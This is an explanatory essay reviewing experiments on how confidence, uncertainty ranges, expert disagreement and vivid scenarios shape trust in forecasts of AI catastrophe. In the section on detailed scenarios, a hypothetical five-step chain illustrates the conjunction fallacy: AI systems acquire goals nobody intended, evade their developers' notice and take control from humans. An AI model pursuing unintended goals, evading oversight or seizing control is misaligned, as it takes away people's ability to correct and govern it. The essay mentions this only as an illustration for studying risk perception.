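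Only about a dozen students read each version of the transcript in the first experiment, so it would be weak evidence alone. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested the idea with more people and with prizes for accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body photograph gave advice, and participants could then revise their guess. The confident adviser was on average 95% sure that the weight lay in a particular ten-pound band, and the unsure adviser was 30% sure. For the first five photographs, some participants had an adviser who was always right and others had one who was always wrong. Participants saw the true weight after each guess.

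Participants rated the confident adviser who was right as the most credible (4.00) and the confident adviser who was wrong as the least credible (2.23). The unsure advisers came in between, at 3.67 when right and 2.84 when wrong. Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved from their own guess towards the advice. Accuracy had a large effect on this shift, but the researchers detected no effect of confidence.

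A second experiment, with 377 people, more closely resembles hearing a forecast about AI. After each photograph, some participants learned whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some had to give up a lottery ticket to find out. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows the adviser's average influence, where 0 means participants ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely.

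| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference between the advisers could easily be due to chance. With no feedback, participants moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's answer, and accurate advisers had no more influence than inaccurate ones. Yet participants who could not check rated the confident adviser's credibility at only 3.54, against 3.20 for the unsure one. Participants gave 4.41 to a confident adviser they knew to be accurate. People may therefore report only modest trust in a confident forecaster and still adopt most of the forecast.

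The participants had no reason to doubt that the advisers were honest and well calibrated, so moving further towards the 95% answer was the right response to what they knew rather than a sign of gullibility.

Among participants who had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Not buying may have been sensible, since the ticket was expensive and the feedback could only help with later photographs. But it is worrying that participants checked the confident adviser less often, because that adviser's wrong answers were more dangerous, as people followed them further. If readers of AI forecasts do the same, they will scrutinise hedged forecasts more than confident ones.

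Sah and colleagues offer several reasons why Price and Stone's students, who did see the results, still preferred the overconfident adviser. The students made no predictions of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they had less reason to keep track. The two advisers also differed by only 15 points, compared with 65 in the weight-guessing experiments, so the students may not have noticed the exaggeration. The Brier scores above support this second explanation, because they show that the students had little to detect.

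How a speaker conveys confidence also affects whether listeners punish it. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments in which participants compared a confident person with a cautious one as a possible collaborator or adviser. Some of the confident people expressed their confidence in words, and others showed it only in their manner, such as their posture or tone of voice. Both kinds of confidence made a good first impression.

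Participants then learned how the two people had performed. They rated a person who had made overconfident *statements* below the cautious one, but still rated a person with an overconfident *manner* above the cautious one. The researchers argue that a loud voice doesn't commit the speaker to a particular claim, so the speaker can plausibly deny having been sure. When they clearly tied the confident manner to a claim that could turn out false, the advantage disappeared and overconfidence hurt the speaker's rating.

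This suggests that an AI commentator who speaks with great authority but gives no date or probability is unlikely to lose credibility, whatever happens. Someone who says "95% by 2030" risks more credibility, although that forecast is far more useful.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Most of the experiments above do not separate two things that an adviser can be unsure about. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated them in 11 experiments with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

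Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of how the advisers worded their predictions. A confident adviser said that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, while an unsure adviser began with "I am not sure, but I think". Others confidently gave uncertain advice, for example by giving the Cubs a 57% chance, calling them more likely to win, or predicting that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points. The advice was always good, because the researchers based it on betting markets.

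Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were not sure, but not for giving probabilities or ranges. They sometimes rated advisers who gave probabilities or ranges higher than those who predicted a definite outcome. When choosing between two advisers, most participants chose the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was that they disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". The researchers concluded that advisers benefit from sounding confident but gain nothing from false certainty.

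Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, measured whether people followed an adviser's advice, which is different from whether they liked the adviser. Across 12 experiments, 17,615 participants predicted things like the total points in a football game or the number of deaths from COVID-19 by a certain date. They then saw an adviser's best guess, usually from a statistical model, and could earn money by getting closer to the correct answer. At least half of them also saw an interval around the guess. For example, everyone in one experiment learned that the model's best guess was 45 points, and some also saw its estimate of a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

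Adding an interval made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In the ten experiments on sport, participants chose the adviser's number over their own about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The difference went in this direction in nine of the ten and was statistically significant in five. It did not depend on whether people had seen the adviser's past performance or whether the advice was good. Gaertig and Simmons say that many of their experiments were probably too small to detect such a small effect reliably. But the evidence is strong that intervals do not put people off much, contrary to what many advisers fear.

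They suggest two reasons why an interval might help. An adviser who claims to know exactly how many points two teams will score is not very believable. An interval also lets people check their own guess, since someone who predicted 75 points and sees a range of 30 to 60 has good reason to reconsider.

This distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict between the confidence heuristic and the finding that people accept uncertainty. People dislike it when an adviser sounds unsure, but they mostly don't mind being told that an event is uncertain. Ann, who is certain that the risk from AI is about 10%, confidently gives an uncertain forecast, a combination that Gaertig and Simmons's participants liked. Ben says "I'm not sure, but I'd say 90%", which is almost exactly the wording they marked down. If the results carry over to AI, Ann should seem the better expert, even though Ben's forecast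 is much closer to predicting catastrophe for certain.

A plausible reason for this reaction is that "I'm not sure" suggests somebody else might know more, while "There is a 57% chance" suggests that the adviser has studied the matter and that nobody could do much better. This inference can mislead people about AI, because a speaker who gives a firm 10% may not have noticed how little anybody knows.

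The distinction does not explain why Price and Stone's students preferred the extreme adviser, since both of their advisers gave probabilities. People seem not to mind advisers giving probabilities, but they do care whether the number is high. In 2016 Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince reported that people judge a forecaster who gives a team a 70% chance of winning to be more confident, trustworthy and thorough than one who gives it 30%, and think the forecast is more accurate. This is a mistake, because giving one team a 30% chance means giving its opponent 70%. People focus on the event the forecaster names and treat a low probability as a lack of conviction.

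Bagchi and Ince's finding suggests that a forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance may seem less expert than one who gives it 90%, whatever their reasons. The 10% forecaster could remove the disadvantage by giving humanity a 90% chance of survival, which is the same forecast but sounds reassuring. Nobody appears to have tested this with forecasts of extinction. If the effect holds, the phrase p(doom) favours people with high estimates, because it frames forecasts as the chance of doom rather than of survival.

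### When people want a single number

A forecaster who gives a date for human-level AI can give a single year or a range. Gaertig and Simmons's results favour the range, but Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that whether a range is favoured depends on the kind of uncertainty people see. Uncertainty is *epistemic* when the answer is knowable but somebody lacks the information, as with the height of a mountain, and *aleatory* when the answer depends on chance, as with a roll of dice.

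One experiment used two games from the 2023 basketball finals. On the day of the fifth game, 199 participants rated people who had given different answers for the total number of points. The answers for the fourth game, which was already over, came from people who had watched it, and the answers for the fifth came from people who planned to watch it that night. The five answers were the same for both games: 203 points, 200 to 205, 190 to 220, 170 to 230, and 140 to 260. For the finished game, participants thought better of people who gave narrower answers. For the coming game, they preferred answers that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

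The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed only how people saw the uncertainty. In an experiment with 700 participants, they presented a stock's history so that its price looked either more knowable or more random. Those who saw the knowable version leaned more towards job candidates who predicted a single price. Two further experiments, on court settlements and weight loss, produced weaker effects in the same direction.

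People could reasonably see the arrival of human-level AI as predictable or unpredictable. Those who think insiders at AI companies already know roughly when it will come should be impressed by a forecast that names a single year, while those who think it depends on unpredictable discoveries, wars and regulation should find such a forecast suspicious and prefer a range of a decade or so. Neither group should be impressed by "some time between next year and 2150", although that may be the honest answer.

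However, people may not pay close attention to the kind of uncertainty when only an adviser's wording conveys it. In *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) ran five experiments on whether listeners prefer advice whose wording fits the kind of uncertainty. For instance, "I'm fairly sure" seems to suit a question with a knowable answer, and "there's a good chance" a matter of luck. Participants paid only limited attention to the fit. This is compatible with the results of Rude and colleagues, who varied the width of the forecasts rather than the phrasing, but it suggests that subtle differences in wording will not matter much.

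There is good reason to distrust single-number forecasts, whatever listeners prefer. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, analysed a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes. The experts' single-number forecasts varied widely, and their errors appeared to be "fat-tailed", meaning that very large errors were much more common than a bell curve would imply. His simulations show that the average of such forecasts may not settle on a stable value, however many are included. A reader who averages twenty experts' predicted years for human-level AI could therefore get a result that depends mostly on one or two extreme answers.

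### Reflective listeners and unwelcome forecasts

Some listeners reverse the confidence heuristic. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to measure how reflective participants were. Participants who did badly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers more expert. This difference disappeared when the context suggested that a forecaster could be certain.

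Palmeira and Heath also found that an adviser who was very sure of some predictions and unsure of others seemed more expert than one who was equally sure of everything, and could even gain by being less confident on average. Varying confidence is a sensible thing to look for because it suggests that the adviser is responding to evidence, and readers of AI forecasts can check for it before they know whether any of the forecasts will come true. Somebody who is 99% sure about the pace of progress, the motives of future machines and the behaviour of governments is probably not judging each question separately.

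In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students with a higher *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy thinking more, were more likely to prefer the extreme adviser. This apparent discrepancy may arise because enjoying thinking is different from catching one's own mistakes. People who like reading long arguments about AI may still be swayed by a confident author.

A confident forecast can also lose its appeal when the news is bad. Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the tradeoff between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, asked 144 Americans to imagine they owned a small clothing business and had hired two analysts to forecast next year's sales. One analyst was 80% certain and the other 76%. For half of the participants, the surer analyst predicted 5% growth and the other predicted 1%. For the rest, the predictions were swapped.

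Participants rated which analyst they would rely on using a nine-point scale, where 5 meant no preference and 9 meant relying on the surer analyst. They averaged 6.61 when the surer analyst was the more optimistic one, but 5.31 when the surer analyst was less optimistic, which is too close to 5 to count as a preference. They also found the surer analyst less warm and less competent, but no less honest, when the forecast was less optimistic.

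This fits the theory of motivated reasoning, and it suggests that someone who confidently predicts an AI catastrophe starts at a disadvantage compared with someone who confidently predicts safety. But the experiment is a weak test of how confidence compares with optimism. A difference of four percentage points in certainty is hardly noticeable, while one sales forecast was five times the other. Both forecasts were also good news, since sales would grow either way. People may react quite differently to a forecast of disaster than to one of slow growth.

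Stavrova and Evans also asked people to act as forecasters. These participants chose methods that gave more optimistic but less reliable forecasts, and they overestimated how much clients would prefer optimism to confidence. Experts who play down their worries about AI because they expect the public to resent them may be making the same mistake.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

In the experiments, listeners corrected for an adviser's overconfidence only when they had feedback. Forecasts of human extinction lack useful feedback for a more basic reason than the long wait.

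When only one event is forecast, the Brier formula gives the best score to whoever was most extreme in the right direction, so it cannot distinguish a well-calibrated 90% from a lucky guess. In the example of ten events, the 60% adviser won because six of the ten happened. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored this way, because there is no set of similar events in which to count how many occurred.

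Extinction creates a further problem, because only survivors can score the forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance of extinction in the next decade is 10%, and three forecasters say 0%, 10% and 90%.

| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

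The 10% forecaster is right and has the best expected score, but people will only ever see the scores in the second column, where the 0% forecaster does best. The lowest estimate scores best in every world where someone survives to compare the forecasts, whether the true risk was one in ten or one in a million. People who live through a safe decade will therefore be tempted to credit those who flatly denied the danger with more insight than they showed. The 90% forecaster does deserve to lose some credibility after a safe decade.

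A catastrophe short of extinction, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity, would leave survivors who could check the forecasts, but they would have only one event to judge them by. A conditional forecast, such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", cannot be checked until somebody builds it.

### From stocks and sport to AI

People who hear forecasts of AI catastrophe are most like participants in the experiment that never revealed whether the adviser had been right. Sah and colleagues make a similar comparison with politicians and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, too conditional or too distant to check. A speaker risks nothing by sounding confident in such cases, and confidence should help sceptics as much as alarmists.

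The preference for a confident manner is also likely to carry over to AI, because it has appeared with financial advisers, witnesses, sports forecasters and potential colleagues. It is less clear whether people will accept uncertainty in the forecast itself as readily as they did in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments. People know that a baseball game could go either way, so a 57% chance sounds competent. Many don't know what a reasonable forecast of AI catastrophe would look like, so they might hear "somewhere between 1% and 50%" as an admission that the expert has no idea.

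People who read about AI are also in a different position from participants in the weight-guessing experiments, who had one adviser and believed that adviser had seen a better photograph. Readers can find equally qualified experts who contradict each other. Most participants also had to submit a number, whereas a reader can leave the question open, though someone with a high need for closure may be unable to.

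An adviser can also affect listeners without changing their answer. In another set of Woo's experiments, participants who had clear evidence for an answer often became *less* sure of it after an adviser agreed with them hesitantly, especially when the adviser was an expert who was much less sure than they had been. So a hesitant expert who thinks that AI will probably be safe might leave a confident optimist more worried. A survey that recorded only which side people were on would not detect this change.

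People who forecast catastrophe or safety usually also make claims that can be checked sooner, such as when AI will be able to do a certain job, and listeners can judge them by those. In the witness experiments, a confident error about a side issue was enough to damage the whole testimony. A forecaster who wrongly insists that AI will master some task by a certain year may likewise lose credibility on extinction, and so may a sceptic who wrongly insists that it never will. That would be partly fair, because the failed claim is good evidence that the speaker's confidence is unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the arguments for danger or safety are sound.

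## Experiments on scientific uncertainty, expert disagreement and vivid scenarios

Newspapers can report the same estimate of AI risk with a range around the number, with a quote from an expert who rejects it, or as a vivid scenario. Most experiments on how such choices affect readers concern climate science, official statistics or medicine, and only one of those below is about AI.

### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

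*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows each group's average trust on seven-point scales.

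| What participants read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference, while the verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by one point. In the four laboratory experiments combined, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. The verbal caveat reduced trust in both more than ranges did. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website answered questions about it. A range around the unemployment rate made the figure seem less certain to them but did not reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

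AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, concluded that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers is fine. It added that people *should* be less confident in a number once they know its range, which seems right. Readers may also have been partly right to react badly to the verbal caveat, because it left them to guess how wrong the figure might be. The unemployment range extended less than 5% either side of the estimate, but someone who read only "somewhat higher or lower" could easily have imagined a wider one.

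However, readers paid little attention to the width of a range. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width did not change how uncertain participants thought the number was. This matters more for AI than for unemployment. If people notice only that an expert has given a range, "5 to 15%" and "0 to 70%" will sound about equally uncertain to them, although the second conveys almost no information.

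It also helps to include a best guess. In the third experiment, reporting a fall in unemployment as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly reduce trust compared with the bare figure, but giving the same range without the 116,000 reduced it by about half a point. A range on its own can also mislead. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, reanalysed a 24-country study of how people interpret phrases such as "very likely" in climate reports. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant. About three quarters of the time, the best estimate was within five percentage points of the middle of the range. If people treat an expert's range in the same way, a reader who hears that the risk from AI is "between 1% and 49%" may assume the expert's best guess is about 25%, even if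 it is 5%.

Probability words without numbers are even easier to misread. Participants in that study took the climate scientists' phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and printing the numbers beside the words only partly corrected this. Experts also disagree about what such words mean. In Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes a US intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". The analysts who signed it had meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

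### Forecasts that admit to unknowns

Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present, which someone could in principle establish. The closest experiment on forecasts is by Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. They showed a representative sample of Americans a prediction of sea level rise. One group saw only the most likely figure, another also saw a worst case, and a third saw the most likely figure with both a worst and a best case.

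Giving both the best and worst cases increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of what they said, but giving only the worst case did not. According to Stanford News (2019), half of the participants also read that storm surges could add to the damage in unpredictable ways. This admission removed the benefit of giving both cases, and the share of people reporting high trust fell 4.9 percentage points below the share among those who had read only the most likely figure.

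So people seem to like uncertainty when it has limits. Someone who says that sea level will rise by between one and seven feet appears to have worked out what can happen. If they add that other things might happen too, they admit that the range doesn't cover every possibility.

This is awkward for anyone trying to be honest about AI. Warnings often describe only the worst case, which gained the climate scientists nothing. A forecaster could do better by also describing a good outcome, but an honest one would have to add that the technology doesn't exist yet and that the most important considerations may be ones nobody has thought of. A less scrupulous forecaster can leave those caveats out. Reassuring forecasts need the same caveats, because they depend just as much on there being no surprises.

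Howe and colleagues' result comes from one experiment on one topic, and reviews of the wider literature suggest that admitting to unknowns does little harm on average. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty presented. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Disagreement among scientists accounted for most of the negative effects and never had a positive one.

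Newer reviews find smaller differences. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined effect sizes from 71 studies, whereas Gustafson and Rice had mostly compared the direction and significance of effects. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Disagreement had no reliable effect on credibility and made attitudes towards the science less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations. That difference is small enough that someone who had read about the disagreement would still have about a 47% chance of holding a more favourable attitude than someone who hadn't. Numerical uncertainty had a similar effect on attitudes (−0.15), contrary to the earlier review, but only three of the studies measured it.

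Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect of stating uncertainty on trust in the source. In 23 of the studies, there was no detectable effect. AI researchers who hide uncertainty for fear of losing the public's trust are therefore probably too worried. The averages conceal differences, though. Most of the experiments also showed people only one message, so a forecaster who states uncertainty may still be at a disadvantage against a more confident rival.

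### When experts disagree

Suppose two weather forecasters agree that the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%. Two others disagree, one saying 30% and the other 50%. A listener has about the same information in both cases, but most people prefer the first pair. The psychologist Michael Smithson called this *conflict aversion*.

Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 North Americans to imagine running an art gallery that had inherited two collections of 20 works, some possibly fake. A pair of experts had examined each collection. In one version, the first pair were unsure about some works and judged that between 8 and 12 were genuine, while in the second pair one expert said 8 and the other said 12. When participants saw summaries like these, 65% of their choices favoured hiring the unsure experts over the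 disagreeing ones. The figure was 57% when they saw the verdict on each work. More than 80% of choices favoured a pair who agreed on an exact number over either of the other pairs.

The disagreeing experts deserved some of this, because if one says 8 and the other says 12, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two experts who say "between 8 and 12" may both be right. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, suggested as a second reason that a listener can agree with two vague experts but has to contradict at least one of two who disagree. That would be especially unpleasant for someone with a high need for closure.

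Expert disagreement seems to put people off mostly because it makes them doubt the experts. In three experiments in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) gave people the claims of two online bloggers about things like a new medicine or a gamble. Either both bloggers said 30 to 70%, or one said 30% and the other 70%. Participants found the disagreeing bloggers less credible and had a weaker preference for what the bloggers described. When the researchers made up for the lost credibility, the effect on preferences shrank.

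Conflict aversion may nevertheless matter less outside the laboratory, where people rarely choose between experts who disagree and experts who are vague. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025) reports that participants overwhelmingly avoided a gamble with conflicting odds in favor of an otherwise identical one with vague odds. When the alternative was a smaller but certain sum of money, they treated conflicting and vague odds alike. Zhu and colleagues did find a difference between people who saw only conflicting information and people who saw only vague information. The aversion can therefore appear without a side-by-side comparison, but the comparison seems to make it much stronger.

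Most of these examples involved something good, such as genuine paintings or winning money, which is a bigger complication for applying them to AI. Smithson found in 1999 that people's preferences were almost evenly split when the outcome was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred the experts who disagreed, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. Disagreement still made the experts less credible, however the question was framed.

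Shou, Gulliver and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Investigation of Treatment Decisions under Ambiguity and Conflict*, obtained a related result from 805 Australians early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They described imaginary treatments by how many patients would be cured or how many would remain ill. When told how many would remain ill, participants did not significantly prefer a treatment with an exact figure of 50% to one with an agreed range of 35 to 65%. But they did prefer the treatment with the exact figure to one for which one medical experiment showed 35% and another showed 65%. Conflicting results also reduced their trust in the sources.

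If these findings apply to AI catastrophe, people would probably not mind a vague forecast much, and may even welcome a dissenting expert when the others predict disaster. But the disagreement would probably also make them trust all the experts less. Experts disagree far more about AI than they did in any of these experiments, so the loss of trust could be larger too. Nobody appears to have tested this.

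A journalist can avoid the problem of expert disagreement by writing that experts put the risk "between 0 and 70%", which is roughly where the middle 90% of answers fell in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. This sounds as if experts agree on a vague estimate, which readers tolerate, but hardly any expert holds that view. Most would give a much narrower range and think that people at the other end are badly mistaken.

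Confident forecasters, whether they predict doom or safety, can avoid readers' dislike of expert conflict by not mentioning other experts. Dissenters have an easier job than forecasters. A sceptic can weaken a warning just by being visibly qualified and unconvinced, without persuading anyone that AI is safe, and a pessimist can weaken a reassurance in the same way. Gustafson and Rice note that misinformation campaigns about tobacco and climate change used the idea of "unsettled science" like this. Those campaigns exaggerated the disagreement, but experts do disagree about AI, so readers are being sensible if they trust each expert a little less after hearing about it.

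### Detailed scenarios

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a book chapter on the cognitive biases that could distort people's judgment of global risks. Some should make people too worried and others too complacent. Yudkowsky already believed that AI was dangerous, but most of his evidence came from psychologists with no interest in the question, and much of it can be compared with later work.

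One of his examples was an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982 and reported in 1983. They asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another considered a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities.

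An invasion and a break in relations together cannot be more probable than a break in relations alone, because whenever both happen, relations end. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging otherwise the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion makes the story better by giving a reason for the break, and people judge probability partly by how good the story is.

A scenario about AI usually has many more parts. Suppose one has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do.

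| Step | Chance that everything so far happens |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over most AI research | 80% |
| Progress speeds up sharply | 64% |
| The new systems have goals nobody intended | 51% |
| Their developers fail to notice in time | 41% |
| The systems take control from humans | 33% |

If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing could easily estimate it at closer to 80%. A dated scenario such as AI 2027 also specifies months, companies and governments, and each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less likely to come true as written.

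Reassuring scenarios have the same weakness. Someone might argue that developers will notice dangerous behaviour and report it, governments will respond, rival companies will comply, and the repairs will work. If each of these five steps is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that they all happen is also 33%.

The 33% covers only one route to catastrophe. If there were a 20% chance of catastrophe by some other route whenever this one failed, the total would be about 46%. Splitting nearly any event into enough steps can also make it look unlikely. Ten steps at 50% each multiply to about one in a thousand, but the later steps are often much more likely than 50% once the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky later called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

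The conjunction fallacy has survived much criticism. Ralph Hertwig argued that it disappears when researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description, and that some participants misunderstand the word "and". He and Kahneman tested this together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The effect persisted under some wordings that Hertwig had expected to eliminate it, though the two still disagreed about why. Their dispute has little bearing on the Istanbul result, because each analyst there saw only one version and could not compare the two.

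A better defence of the analysts is that the first group's estimate was the worse one. People asked about a break in relations may not have thought of many ways it could happen. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so spelling out the possibilities made the estimates more accurate.

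A detailed AI scenario could both inform and mislead the same reader. Someone who has never been able to picture how software might harm billions of people could rightly raise their estimate of the general risk after reading a plausible account, but they would be wrong to think that events will probably follow that account.

### Stories about victims

Tabi Ward and colleagues ran an experiment on vividness with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote short stories about AI risks including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI before and after reading one story.

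Every story increased concern, but the ones about a victim increased it significantly more. Participants found those stories more vivid, and this statistically accounted for the difference. This doesn't prove that vividness was the cause, because the researchers varied whether a story was about a victim, not how vivid it was. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that stories also increased people's perception of environmental risks and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances.

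Evidence is mixed for the idea behind these experiments, that people respond more to one identifiable victim than to many anonymous ones. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated a well-known experiment on charitable donations with many more people and found no such effect. It may be easier to change how concerned people are than how much they donate. Ward and colleagues' result is still good evidence about concern straight after reading a story, but they didn't measure how likely participants thought the harms were, or whether the concern lasted.

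Their topics were also mostly small or familiar harms, and extinction has no identifiable victim yet, though a writer can invent one. The most effective story in the experiment was about a nerve agent designed with AI, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. That is a little surprising, since people might be expected to dismiss a disaster that hasn't happened.

The number of victims seems to affect people much less. Yudkowsky described a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues in which people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in ponds of oil. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to be similarly insensitive when the victims are all of humanity. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that most people don't think of extinction as uniquely worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone,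 although more of them do when they consider the long future that would be lost. An advocate who replaces "billions could die" with "everyone could die" may therefore gain less than expected.

### Dismissing what sounds like science fiction

Scenarios with details and victims should make people more worried about AI, though the unfamiliarity of the risk should reduce that worry. Yudkowsky argued that people judge risks by the examples they can remember, and no one can remember a human extinction. He cited people in flood-prone areas who decline flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidizes it. Later evidence on floods supports him. Justin Gallagher showed in 2014 that Americans buy more flood insurance in the year after a large flood, and that the number of policies then steadily falls back to its earlier level.

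People can fear disasters that have no precedent. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that strong opponents of nuclear power knew it killed very few people in a typical year, but opposed it because they thought it could cause a widespread catastrophe. Technical experts agreed about the typical year but saw less potential for disaster.

The difference may lie in how easily people can picture the disaster. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about hard ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it than students who hadn't tried. It was a small study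 by current standards, but it suggests that asking people to picture a strange catastrophe can make it seem less likely to them if they can't picture it.

Being easy to imagine may not be enough to make people fear AI. Films have made a machine uprising very easy to picture, but they may also have taught people to treat the idea as fiction. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky called the general habit of treating whatever sounds absurd as improbable the *absurdity heuristic*. In the 2008 chapter he also warned of the opposite problem, that people who have seen a film about killer robots may reason from it as if it had happened.

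No experiment appears to have separated these effects, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give people the same argument for danger with and without science-fiction language, replacing "a rogue superintelligence" with "software that its operators can no longer shut down", and compare how likely they thought the outcome was. If the absurdity heuristic matters, the plainer version should make the outcome seem more likely, especially to people who don't already worry about AI.

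The heuristic has some merit. Most predictions that sound absurd do turn out to be wrong, and a busy person can't examine them all. But it works badly when technology changes quickly, because much of what exists now would have sounded absurd not long ago. An idea's appearance in a film isn't evidence for or against it.

Accusing people of bias isn't an argument about AI either. Yudkowsky warned in the same chapter that learning about biases can make people worse thinkers if they look for them only in their opponents. A believer can dismiss every doubt as the absurdity heuristic, and a sceptic can dismiss every scenario as the conjunction fallacy, without either of them checking whether the scenario's steps are plausible.

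### Underestimating exponential growth

People are bad at projecting exponential growth in their heads. In such growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Most participants' answers were far too low.

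This could make forecasts of rapid AI progress sound exaggerated. Suppose that AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this task length doubles every seven months. After five doublings, or just under three years, they could complete tasks that take 32 hours. Someone who saw the length grow by half an hour in the past seven months, and expected it to keep growing at that rate, would predict three and a half hours. A forecaster who said 32 would seem to them to have a motive for exaggerating.

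In 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to assume that COVID-19 infections were growing in a straight line, and so underestimated their growth. Teaching people to avoid this mistake increased their support for social distancing. A similar lesson might make people take short AI timelines more seriously, though it would have less effect on anyone who accepts that AI is improving quickly but doesn't think this makes it dangerous.

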